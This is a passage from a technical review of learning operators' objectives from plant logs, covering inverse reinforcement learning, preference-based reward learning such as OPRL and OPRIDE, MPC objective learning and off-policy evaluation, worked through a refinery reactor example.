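Lazzati and colleagues also show that if a log contains only the experts' own actions, and the experts always act the same way in the same state, every reward in the sub-feasible set scores their action at least as high, at that moment, as any alternative. Suppose an operator gives up two tonnes by cutting the feed, to prevent a shutdown an hour later. The obvious explanation is that the cut is undesirable in the moment but worthwhile because of what it prevents. But if nobody ever held the feed steady in that situation, the analyst can't rule out a plant where holding it steady would have been harmless. The analyst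 can then be sure only of rewards that score the cut itself at least as high as holding steady, and these are not much more useful than copying the operator. Knowing what the alternative leads to can remove this restriction, so a dynamics model or a few logged exceptions could help a lot.

### Goals or mistakes?

All this assumes that the operators choose well, or nearly so. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine what behaviour reveals without that assumption. They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into actions and includes any biases. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. For example, the reactor's log would be the same whether its operators dislike heat and choose sensibly, have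 no preference and pick low feed out of habit, or want overheating but consistently do the opposite of what would cause it.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help identify the objective. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both barely lengthens the program, so the explanation that people want the opposite of what they seem to want is about as simple as the explanation that they act sensibly. The "habit" explanation is among the simplest of all. A realistic account of human biases probably needs a much longer program, though their argument for this is informal. Observing people in more situations doesn't solve the problem either.

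Refinery software designers can assume that operators don't want to overheat the reactor, but that belief comes from outside the log, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's point. They call such beliefs *normative assumptions* and hope that a few modest ones will be enough. For the reactor, the narrower practical question is whether the 10 hours at high feed were deliberate or accidental.

One modest assumption is a limit on how badly people do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines an optimal expert with weaker ones whose shortfall has a known upper limit. Suppose the reactor also had a night crew that always ran at high feed, and that this was at most 3 an hour worse than low feed. Then 10 − (12 − p) can't exceed 3, which narrows p from 2 or more to between 2 and 5. Disagreement between crews is therefore useful, especially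 when the weaker crew acts very differently but does nearly as well.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) don't assume that any demonstrator is optimal. They set a limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short of optimal and keep only the rewards that satisfy every limit, so adding demonstrators never enlarges the set. They also prove that maximum-entropy and ranking methods can remain wrong by a fixed amount in cases where the error bound for the paper's method becomes arbitrarily small. Their experiments used grid worlds and language models, not plants.

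The weak point of both methods is the declared limit. Someone has to state it in units of an objective that nobody knows yet, and a limit that is too tight rules out the true objective. For example, if managers declared that the night crew lost at most 1.5 an hour, we would infer that p is at most 3.5 and get a definite but wrong answer to the catalyst question.

Errors in the assumed model of behaviour matter too. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), inference that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error in that assumption. Inference that assumes noisy but sensible choices tolerates many kinds of error, in that the inferred reward still leads to the right actions in the same environment. It may not do so once the environment changes. In the reactor example, every value of β leads to low feed with the old catalyst, but different values lead to different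 actions with the new one. None of the standard models tolerates wrong assumptions about how the environment responds or how much people discount the future. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be entirely correct, but they cite experiments in which more accurate models gave more accurate rewards.

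### Reasons that nobody logged

The most important practical cause of ambiguity may be that operators know things the plant's historian doesn't store. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which doctors always give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, standard methods may conclude that B is better and that doctors get it wrong a quarter of the time. An operator who cuts the feed after an unrecorded phone call about a full tank could also seem to be making a mistake.

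Benac and colleagues estimate how much information might be missing. They fit one reward to everyone, then find the smallest adjustments to each episode's reward that would make the recorded actions look optimal. In simulated navigation tasks, the adjustments averaged 1.1 or 1.2 when one yes-or-no fact was hidden, and 2.7 when two independent facts were hidden. For intensive-care treatment of low blood pressure, the shared reward matched 63% of clinicians' actions, and the adjusted rewards matched 89%.

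We can't attribute that whole improvement to missing information, because adjustments fitted separately to each patient's stay would improve the match whatever the cause. The method also assumes that the clinicians were nearly optimal, so two doctors with different habits would look the same as one doctor with hidden knowledge. Still, the average adjustment was 5.6 when the method had all the recorded measurements and 13.7 when it had only the time, so adjustments do seem to grow when information is missing.

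Hidden information does more damage when it affects the outcome as well as the action. Statisticians call such an unrecorded common cause a *hidden confounder*. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that the average recorded result after an action is then no longer a reliable guide to the action's effect. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a car slowing down, which affects both what the driver behind it does and the distance between the cars. If the data omit the slowing, inverse reinforcement learning may not produce a policy that performs as well as the driver.

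*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates unrecorded factors that the expert knew about from those the expert didn't. In a plant, the operator knows about an unlogged phone call but may not know that a sticking valve is letting through more feed than requested. If the log stores the actual flow, the extra feed looks like the operator's decision.

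One remedy for unknown disturbances is to use older records. If a disturbance fades within k steps, records from more than k steps ago are unaffected by the current one, so they can help separate the operator's intended action from the disturbance. This assumes that the disturbance adds to the intended action, and it works less well when disturbances last longer, because older records are less informative about the present state. The method also learns to predict the operator's actions, not the reward, so it would solve only part of the problem here.

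Some of the missing context is written down. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) reports that operators in a particle accelerator's control room rely heavily on an electronic shift log separate from the control system. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* describes a better arrangement at a research plant, where an electronic journal links each run to the ambient conditions, equipment changes and anonymised operator information.

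### Whose decision was it?

Automatic controllers make many of the recorded moves. A temperature controller may move a cooling valve hundreds of times in a night while the operator changes its setpoint once. An analyst who treats the valve movements as the operator's actions will learn how an engineer tuned the controller. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a guide to the pitfalls of plant data, recommends asking the plant's control engineers or historian administrator about control logic and data compression, either of which can mislead someone who sees only the stored values.

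Researchers can separate these sources more easily on a simulator. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) lists separate fields for controls a person adjusted, switches to manual operation, the setting an AI system suggested, and how far the person's choice differed from it. The last two fields will matter more as plants adopt advisory software. If an operator accepts a suggestion because checking it would take too long, the log records the software's suggestion as if it were the operator's own preference.

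Operators also differ from one another, and the same operator can vary from day to day. At the accelerator, when no alarm has sounded and no experimenter has asked for a change, operators decide how finely to tune the equipment. One said that they are pickier when a shift is slow. An accelerator isn't a process plant, but paper mill operators are probably pickier on quiet nights too. An analyst who pools data from different shifts, as the Dow study pooled data from several planners, may find an average preference that no operator holds. Fitting each operator separately avoids this but leaves less data for each, and the analyst could still mistake a difference in workload for one in preference.

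Procedures can hide preferences completely. Suppose the reactor's written rules forbid temperatures above 180 °C without a supervisor's permission. Operators would then run at low feed almost all the time even if they didn't mind the heat, so p could be anything from zero upwards. The inferred penalty would reflect the rule and would mislead the plant as soon as somebody relaxed it. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work in which a wrong assumption about the available options made reward inference fail catastrophically. Habits are harder to detect than rules because they aren't written down.

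Errors under pressure also make it harder to tell which objective an operator is pursuing. In the formaldehyde simulator used by Amazu and colleagues, the hardest scenario combined a flood of alarms with a cooling-water fault that only a field worker could repair. The control-room operator's task was to prevent a plant shutdown for 18 minutes. The log would show a reactor in trouble even if the operator made excellent decisions, and poor decisions would be weak evidence of what the operator wanted, since the researchers had given everyone the same goal.

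Random slips would do limited harm, because the usual models allow for some. But alarm floods cause repeated errors in the same kinds of situation, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that such errors distort inference that assumes errors are random. If 8 of the reactor's 10 high-feed hours were slips during alarm floods, removing them would raise the maximum-entropy estimate of the penalty from 6.6 to 8.2.

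### What narrows the set

A plant that has run under varied conditions provides more information than one that hasn't. If fresh catalyst once gave 13.5 tonnes an hour at high feed and the operators still chose low feed, and chose well, then p is at least 3.5. Rolland and colleagues give the exact condition under which two environments are different enough to identify the reward, up to a constant added everywhere:

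$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1.$$

Here T¹ and T² hold the transition probabilities in the two environments for each action, γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. Each environment has one free number per state, which makes 2|S| in all. When the condition holds, comparing the two policies fixes all but one of these numbers. This assumes that both policies optimize the same reward and follow the maximum-entropy model with a known amount of randomness.

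The condition fails whenever the state includes something that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather or customer demand. We then can't identify the reward completely, no matter how many experts we observe. Much of this ambiguity is harmless, since a bonus for mild weather wouldn't change any decision, and Rolland and colleagues show that a reward can sometimes carry over to a new environment without being fully identified. Limiting the reward to a short list of terms also helps if the list is right. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers exact transfer unrealistic with finite data and aims for rewards that are nearly right across a range of conditions.

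Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the conditions under which an expert demonstrates a task. Their algorithm first requests a demonstration under each available condition, then returns to the conditions where there is most left to learn. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. Changing the conditions on a running plant would be a new trial, which we want to avoid, but engineers could change them on a training simulator. They might also use the idea to decide which past periods to examine first.

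Knowing the constraints lets an analyst tell when operators had a real choice. An analyst who adds the 180 °C rule to the model will no longer mistake obedience for dislike of heat, and can look at the hours when a supervisor had given permission to exceed the limit. Those hours may be few, but only they contain information about the penalty.

Sometimes the quickest way to narrow the set of possible objectives is to ask the operators. In the catalyst problem, they need to answer only one question, whether they would run at 185 °C for four more tonnes an hour. People could also check a reward function that software has already inferred. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) pair a stretch of behaviour with an alternative from the same starting point and show the reward each receives, so that a person can work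 out what the reward function favours. They tested this on a neural network standing in for a person, in a simple game about rescuing people from a fire, so it isn't known whether operators would spot errors in a reward function this way.

Operators' answers can also mislead. A reward model trained on comparisons can learn to reward the wrong feature, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can shift with the order of the questions. Trusting what operators say is also a normative assumption, though probably a safer one than assuming that everything they did was deliberate.

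## What is gained by asking operators to compare stretches of the log?

Operators can compare outcomes they never had to choose between. Even if the reactor's operators chose well, their choices between low and high feed show only that the penalty p for running hot is at least 2. Suppose the log also contains an hour when a partly blocked filter held low-feed output to 8 tonnes. Nobody chose between that hour and an hour at high feed, but an engineer can show an operator both recordings and ask which hour was better. If the operator consistently prefers the 8-tonne hour, p is above 4, which is enough to answer the catalyst question.

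Comparisons also don't require the operators to have acted well. A botched start-up is a poor example to copy, but an operator can still judge that it went worse than another start-up.

### From a log to a policy

Shin and colleagues call their method OPRL, for offline preference-based reward learning. Most earlier methods had to produce the behaviour that people compared, either on a real machine or in a simulator. OPRL replays segments that are already in the log:

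1. Cut the recorded trajectories into short segments and form many random pairs.
2. Ask a person about a few of these pairs, and train several reward models on the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula. The standard version uses an ensemble of seven neural networks that differ only in their random starting values.
3. Find the pair on which the models disagree most, and ask the person which segment is better.
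4. Retrain the models with the new answer and return to step 3, until the person has answered as many questions as planned.
5. Use the learned reward to score every step in the log.
6. Run an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the scored log.

OPRL measures disagreement by the variance of the models' predictions. If a fraction q of the models predict that segment A beats segment B, the variance is q(1 − q). It is zero when all the models agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly.

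Suppose the seven models put the reactor's penalty at 0, 1, 1, 3, 3.5, 6 and 8. The first three predict that an hour at high feed beats an hour at low feed, and the other four predict the opposite. The variance of their predictions is 3/7 × 4/7, or about 0.245, so this is a good pair to ask the operator about. Under the true reward, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of only about 0.047 that the operator prefers high feed.

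The operator will almost certainly pick low feed, and retraining will then raise the three lowest penalties. About one time in 21, the operator will pick high feed, and retraining will shift the models in the wrong direction until later answers correct them.

Once all seven models put the penalty above 2, they rank this pair the same way and OPRL stops selecting it for comparison. They may still rank the high-feed hour and the 8-tonne hour differently, because a penalty of 3 makes the high-feed hour better and a penalty of 6 makes it worse. The operator also finds this comparison harder, because with a true penalty of 5 the two hours differ by only 1, and the operator prefers the 8-tonne hour 73% of the time. If nine operators answered independently, the majority would be right about 93% of the time.

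Counting predictions ignores how confident each model is. Shin and colleagues therefore also tried choosing the question with the largest expected *information gain*:

$$I = H(Y) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(Y \mid \theta_i).$$

Here Y is the person's answer, H is the uncertainty about it, and θ_i is the i-th of M reward models. The first term is the uncertainty of the models' averaged prediction, and the second is the average of each model's own uncertainty. If half the models give A a 95% chance and half give it 5%, the answer should provide about 0.71 bits of information. If they give 55% and 45%, it should provide less than 0.01 bits, because even a model with the right reward would give both options nearly equal chances. The variance of the models' preferred choices is 0.25 in both cases. In practice the simpler measure, ensemble disagreement, performed well, scoring highest on three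 of the five main tasks.

### How well OPRL worked in 2023

None of the tests involved a process plant. Several used mazes, where the software steers a ball to a target and the log records journeys to random destinations. A synthetic oracle answered the questions, always preferring the segment with the higher true return. After 15 questions (five random and ten chosen), the policy for the small maze performed almost as well as one trained with the true reward on a million recorded steps. In the medium maze, 15 questions weren't enough, and Shin and colleagues suspect that comparing routes is a poor way to learn a destination.

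Choosing the questions deliberately, rather than at random, often helped, but not always. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and training on the true reward gives 100, choosing by disagreement scored 93.5 in the small maze, and choosing at random scored 78.2. In a traffic-merging task, random questions scored higher, at 110.1 against 89.0. With another offline learning algorithm, disagreement fell to 54.8 in the small maze, while random questions scored 87.0. These are averages over only three runs, so small differences mean little.

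The cart-pole test best illustrates learning from a log in which nobody was trying to do the task. A random controller had pushed a cart back and forth in 1,000 runs of 200 steps each, and the pole on the cart was upright and in view for an average of 23 steps. The policy that OPRL learned kept it there for 111 steps. Inferring an objective from the recorded actions would have been hopeless, because the controller had none. However, a random controller takes every action in many situations, which plant operators don't do.

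In a pilot study, six people each compared 100 random pairs from the medium maze. The ensemble could not retrain quickly enough between questions, so the algorithm picked 15 of each person's answers to learn from afterwards. With everyone's answers pooled, selecting by disagreement scored 122.6, selecting at random scored 122.5, and using the true reward scored 134.6. People's answers were evidently good enough to learn from, but selecting them by disagreement was no better than selecting at random. Shin and colleagues think the pool was too small for the choice to matter. A plant would have far more segments to choose from, and its models could retrain between shifts.

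### When almost any reward will do

Before testing OPRL, Shin and colleagues ran a check that produced the most important finding for plants. They replaced every reward in standard offline reinforcement learning datasets with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, so that the rewards no longer indicated which states or actions were good. The results below are from one of the four algorithms they tried, and the scores are comparable only within a row.

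| Data | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero reward everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, expert data | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
| Hopping robot, data from a moderately good policy | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Medium maze, journeys to random destinations | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

Both meaningless rewards did slightly better than the true one on the expert data. But in the maze, where the data covered many different goals, performance collapsed without the true reward.

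The algorithm in the table, advantage-weighted regression, shows why this can happen. It looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{log}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{R(s,a) - V(s)}{\eta}\right)\right],$$

where R(s,a) is the return recorded after taking action a in state s, V(s) is the estimated return from that state, and η sets how strongly the difference counts. In other words, it copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. If every reward is zero, every weight is e⁰ = 1 and the algorithm simply copies the log. A constant positive reward can even be informative when some recordings end early, because longer recordings then earn higher returns.

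Policies trained on wrong rewards sometimes outperform the policy that produced the data, so copying can't be the whole explanation. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found this with zero rewards, random rewards and even the true rewards with their signs reversed. They attribute it to pessimism combined with a helpful bias in the data. Pessimism favors policies that stay within the data for a long time. If most such policies also do the task well, the reward hardly matters.

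The simplest example from Li and colleagues is a grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recordings stop early when the player touches lava, but a player who reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm therefore reaches the key with any of the three wrong rewards, while plain copying fails. Li and colleagues expect a similar bias wherever qualified people collect the data or someone intervenes to prevent disasters. Plant logs fit this description fairly well, because trained operators produce them and emergency shutdowns cut the worst episodes short.

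Good performance on this kind of data is therefore no evidence that the software has learned what operators want. In the reactor example, suppose we use the reversed rewards, −10 for low feed and −7 for high feed, and subtract a pessimism penalty of k/√n from each, where n is the number of logged hours in that mode. High feed scores better when k is small, but low feed scores better once k is above about 10.5, because the log has 990 hours of low feed and only 10 of high feed. The policy would then run the old reactor exactly as the operators do, even though its reward is the opposite of theirs.

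This bias is useful if the goal is to keep running the plant as before. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm rarely leaves the states in its data, so it is safe if those states are safe. They also warn that the bias can work against the user, so that even the right reward may lead to the wrong behaviour. For example, if operators have always kept an excessive safety margin, a pessimistic policy may keep it even if they say they prefer a smaller one.

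Li and colleagues recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a control. On a plant, even comparing the actions recommended by a policy trained on the operators' answers and one trained on zero rewards would be informative. If the two policies agree nearly everywhere, the answers have hardly changed how the plant would run.

### Asking fewer and better questions

A reward model can be badly wrong about situations that no sensible policy would enter. For example, in a reactor log with a few runaways, the models might disagree about whether 210 °C is much worse than 200 °C. OPRL could use several questions on this, although any reasonable policy would avoid both temperatures.

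Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose questions by their likely effect on the policy instead. Their method trains a value function V_i for each reward model, which estimates the long-run return instead of the immediate reward. It then picks the two logged segments A and B that maximise

$$\left|\,\big(V_i(A) - V_j(A)\big) - \big(V_i(B) - V_j(B)\big)\,\right|$$

for two of the value functions. This is large when one value function strongly favours A and another strongly favours B. OPRIDE also reduces the discount factor at steps where the value estimates vary most, so an overoptimistic guess about the distant future has less influence.

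The main tests used simulated robot-arm tasks with 1,000 recorded runs each. For each task, 50 runs came from a noisy version of a competent program, and the other 950 came from a version that acted randomly 80% of the time. With ten questions per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 over ten tasks and OPRL averaged 30.4. On a set of navigation tasks, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 and OPRL averaged 27.1.

Yang, Hu and colleagues also ran the wrong-reward check. In a sweeping task, OPRIDE scored 78.5 and a zero reward 29.0, so the answers mattered. In a pushing task, the scores were 59.1 and 57.5, so ten answers added almost nothing. OPRL scored only 10.6 on that pushing task, so a badly learned reward was much worse than a zero reward. In a separate test on pushing, more answers did help OPRIDE, whose score rose from 50.9 with ten questions to 76.8 with 20 and 84.0 with 100.

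OPRIDE has had a larger test with people than OPRL. Fifteen evaluators with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games, and OPRIDE beat the other methods on all five. In *Breakout*, it scored 257 and OPRL scored 126. Control-room operators will probably have less patience for making comparisons than volunteers judging video games, so the results with 10 or 20 questions may be more relevant.

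When operators have compared only a few pairs, software can label more. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, note that real projects may have fewer than a hundred human comparisons. Their method generates new segments with a learned dynamics model and labels them with the reward model, keeping only the labels that the ensemble gives confidently and consistently. This can make training more stable, but the extra labels contain no new information about what people want. For example, if none of the operators' answers involved energy use, the extra labels won't show how much operators care about it. Liu and colleagues also tested LEASE on the benchmark collection where Shin and colleagues found examples of meaningless rewards doing well.

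### Learning what is possible before asking what is wanted

OPRL and OPRIDE learn a reward first and then work out a policy for it. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reverse the order in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. Their software uses the log to learn where different policies would lead before anybody answers a question.

The central idea is the *successor measure*, the discounted number of future visits to each state and action under a given policy. If the reactor stays at high feed forever and γ = 0.9, the discounted number of high-feed hours is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of the policy is then 10 × (12 − p). If the operators' answers change the estimate of p, we can redo this multiplication without working out again what the policy does.

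A real plant has far too many states for a table of visits, so the method approximates the successor measure as a product of two learned vectors:

$$M(s,a;\, s',a') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s',a').$$

F describes where the plant is heading from state s after action a, and B describes a possible destination. The vector z, typically a few hundred numbers long, specifies the task, and each choice of z comes with its own policy. People's comparisons are needed only to find z. If b_A and b_B are the averages of B over segments A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

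$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z^{\top}(b_A - b_B)}}.$$

Finding the best z is a convex problem when F and B are held fixed, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local solution. A second stage also adjusts F and B, which makes the problem harder but usually improves the policy.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues say that this avoids learning a reward model. They don't train a separate network for the reward, but their derivation assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the entries of B, with weights fixed by z. This is still an assumption about what people want, and it is harder for an operator to inspect than a list of seven costs.

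The tests used simulated robots, and a program gave most of the answers. With 2,000 comparisons per task, the method averaged 762.9 on four walking-robot tasks, against 253.8 for OPRL. On a four-legged robot, cutting the comparisons to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. The advantage was much smaller on three robot-manipulation datasets with real human answers, where the method scored 70.2, 89.0 and 71.2, and the best competing method scored 76.3, 75.1 and 70.0.

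The researchers deliberately avoided the benchmark collection where wrong rewards do well. Their main data came from software designed to seek out unfamiliar states, which few plant managers would allow. Even with this data, the method failed when a moving point had to reach the bottom right corner of a square. It scored 6.2 on that task, compared with 926.6 for the top left corner. The researchers mainly blame the log's thin coverage of the bottom right. A rarely used operating mode could cause the same problem in a plant log.

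### Learning a predictive controller's objective

The work closest to process control concerns *model predictive control* (MPC), which many large plants already use. An MPC controller uses a model of the process to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Engineers must give it an objective function to minimise, and tuning that function by hand takes experience and repeated trials. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) instead learn the function from pairwise comparisons. They fit a cost σ so that the preferred run in each pair tends to have the lower cost, using the Bradley-Terry formula with σ in place of the negative reward. The controller can then minimise σ directly while still satisfying its written constraints.

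The researchers simulated 50 new runs of three masses connected by springs, each under a controller with randomly chosen settings. They then used a formula to pick the better run in each pair, so despite the title, the comparisons came from neither people nor a log. In the first test, the better run was the one with the lower value of a hidden quadratic cost, which penalised positions, speeds and forces.

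With 20 comparisons, the learned controller's average cost was 35.5% higher than that of a controller given the hidden cost function. With 400 comparisons the gap was 4.3%, and with 1,000 it was 1.3%. As in the Dow study, the controller could perform well even when the learned weights were wrong. The learned functions usually had large terms for interactions between different positions and speeds, although the hidden function had none.

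In the second test, the formula ranked runs by how soon they settled and used peak force to break ties. No quadratic cost can express that rule exactly. After 20 comparisons, the learned cost predicted 90.6% of new comparisons correctly, compared with 83.2% for random costs. But the controller that minimised the learned cost took a median of 16 steps to settle, while controllers with random costs took 10. A cost that ranks existing runs well can produce a poor controller, because minimising the cost can select a run unlike any in the data. With 1,000 comparisons, the median for the learned cost fell to 8 steps.

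Krupa and colleagues needed hundreds of comparisons to outperform the controllers that had produced the data. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tries to reduce that number. One of its two strategies scores each available pair of runs by multiplying the model's uncertainty about the answer by a measure of diversity. The diversity measure is necessary because two almost identical runs always have nearly equal costs, which makes the model's uncertainty about them high. A plant log contains thousands of quiet nights that look alike, and choosing pairs by uncertainty alone could leave operators comparing those nights with each other.

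El Hasnaouy and colleagues also require both runs in a pair to start from the same state. Otherwise a run that began in an easy position may win regardless of how well the controller handled it. The 2025 study had paired runs with different starting points. A plant log rarely contains two stretches that begin in exactly the same state, so engineers would have to use similar ones, matched on feedstock and equipment condition as well as temperature. An operator might mark down the 8-tonne hour because of the blocked filter rather than the lost output, but excluding that hour would also remove the comparison needed to answer the catalyst question.

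The second strategy avoids the matching problem by creating new pairs. It picks a starting state unlike those already in the data and runs both the current learned controller and an earlier one from that state. In simulations, both strategies needed fewer comparisons than random selection to produce behaviour that matched the stated preferences. Only the first could work from a log alone, since the second needs either new trials on the plant or a simulator good enough to replace them.

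## What is gained by asking what would have happened?

An engineer can pick an hour when the reactor ran at low feed and ask the operator either what would have happened if the operator had raised the feed (a *forecast* question) or whether that would have been better (a *judgement* question). The forecast depends only on how the plant behaves, so a good enough model could supply it, but the judgement also depends on what the operator wants.

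Either question can cover actions that are rare in the log or missing from it. The recorded hour and the imagined one also start from the same moment, so engineers don't have to match feedstock and equipment condition, as they do when comparing two logged periods.

Most published work uses forecasts of what would have happened to evaluate a policy rather than to learn a reward. This is *off-policy evaluation*, estimating how well one policy would do from data recorded under another. It takes the reward as given, so it can't be used to learn what operators want. But once a reward has been learned and a policy trained on it, off-policy evaluation can help the plant's staff decide whether to run that policy. With one addition, the same forecasts could also help to learn the reward.

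### Evaluating a policy from other people's decisions

Suppose engineers want to evaluate a policy that runs the reactor at high feed half the time. Its average under the true reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5 an hour. The average reward in the log is 9.97, because the operators ran at high feed in only 1% of hours.

Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, describe three standard ways to correct for this when each decision has its own immediate result. *Importance sampling* gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often than the operators did. If π_e is the policy to evaluate, π_b the behaviour policy and r_i the reward in record i, the estimate is

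$$\hat{V}_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i\, r_i, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_e(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

Each high-feed hour gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, each low-feed hour gets about 0.505, and the estimate comes out at 8.5. But the 10 high-feed hours now carry half the total weight. If a faulty pump had cut the reward in one of them from 7 to 0, the estimate would have fallen by 0.35. The same loss in a low-feed hour would have lowered it by less than 0.004. (Over a sequence of decisions the ratios multiply, which makes the weights more extreme still.)

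Importance sampling also needs *common support*, which means that in every state, the operators must have had some chance of taking each action the new policy might take. If they never run at high feed, the weight for high feed has a zero in the denominator.

The *direct method* fits a reward model to the log and uses it to score the actions the new policy would take. This avoids extreme weights, but any error in the model carries over into the estimate. If the model scores high feed at 9 instead of 7, the estimate is 9.5.

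The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the direct method and uses the recorded rewards to correct it:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\hat{R}(s_i, \pi_e) + \rho_i\big(r_i - \hat{R}(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here R̂(s_i, π_e) is the model's average score for the actions the new policy would take in state s_i. In the 10 high-feed hours the model's score is 2 too high, so the correction is 10 × 50 × (−2) / 1,000 = −1, which lowers the estimate from 9.5 to 8.5.

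The doubly robust estimate is also protected against wrong weights, hence its name. If an analyst wrongly believed that operators chose high feed 2% of the time, importance sampling would give about 6.8. With a correct reward model, the doubly robust estimate would still be 8.5, because the model would have no error for the weights to correct. The doubly robust estimate goes wrong when both the model and the weights are wrong.

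### Adding a forecast without distorting the log

When the log has few or no records of an action, an expert's forecast might fill the gap. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, call such forecasts *counterfactual annotations*. They had medicine in mind, where one might ask a clinician how a different treatment would have affected a patient.

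They show with a small example that a perfectly accurate annotation can spoil the estimate. In plant terms, suppose clean and dirty feedstock arrive equally often. A batch from clean feedstock meets its specification and earns a reward of 1, while a batch from dirty feedstock fails and earns 0. The feed rate makes no difference, so every policy has an expected reward of 1/2.

The operators have always used the low rate, and the log contains one batch made from clean feedstock and one from dirty. Engineers want to evaluate a policy that uses the high rate for clean feedstock and the low rate for dirty. An operator tells them, correctly, that the clean batch would also have met its specification at the high rate.

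The obvious step is to add this answer to the log as a third batch. The log then seems to show operators choosing each rate half the time with clean feedstock. The real clean batch gets a weight of 0 / 0.5 = 0, the imagined one 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the dirty one 1. The estimate is

$$\frac{0 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0}{3} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

It is too high because two of the three batches now come from clean feedstock, which in reality arrives only half the time.

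Tang and Wiens's remedy is to split each annotated record's weight between what happened and what the annotator says would have happened. The real clean batch gets a share α and the imagined one gets 1 − α. The dirty batch has no annotation, so it keeps its full weight. The new policy never uses the low rate for clean feedstock, so the real clean batch adds nothing to the estimate. The imagined one has an importance weight of 1 / (1 − α), which cancels its share of 1 − α, so it adds its full reward of 1. The dirty batch adds 0, so the average over the two kinds of feedstock is 1/2 for any α between 0 and 1.

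In general, let g^ã be the forecast reward for an untaken action ã, and let the shares w for each record add up to 1. The estimate from one record is

$$\hat{v} = w^{a}\rho^{a} r + \sum_{\tilde{a} \neq a} w^{\tilde{a}} \rho^{\tilde{a}} g^{\tilde{a}}.$$

Each weight ρ is the new policy's probability of taking an action in a given state, divided by that action's average share of the weight in that state. The estimate is right on average if the annotations are right on average and there are some records or annotations for every action the new policy might take.

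If every untaken action has an annotation and all the shares are equal, the formula reduces to multiplying each result, real or forecast, by the chance that the new policy would take that action. It no longer needs the behaviour policy, which makes it much more convenient to use on a plant, where nobody has written down how operators choose.

Annotation is much harder when decisions come in sequence, because the annotator has to forecast everything that follows the changed action, with the new policy making all the later decisions. An operator would have to imagine raising the feed at 3:10 a.m. and then handing the reactor to unfamiliar software for the rest of the shift. Tang and Wiens accept that this may be impossible in practice. It is more natural for annotators to assume that the usual people will make the later decisions, and Tang and Wiens correct the resulting error with an approximate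 model built from the log.

The method was tested on a simulator of patients with sepsis, using 50 datasets of 1,000 treatment episodes each. The task was to estimate the value of various treatment policies and judge whether each was at least as good as the behaviour policy.

| Method | Typical error in value | Correct verdicts | Worse policies passed as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.113 | 76.5% | 33.7% |
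| Annotations added as new records | 0.128 | 50.0% | 11.6% |
| Split weights, forecasts assume the new policy | 0.013 | 95.7% | 4.5% |
| Split weights, forecasts assume the usual policy | 0.070 | 86.8% | 22.0% |
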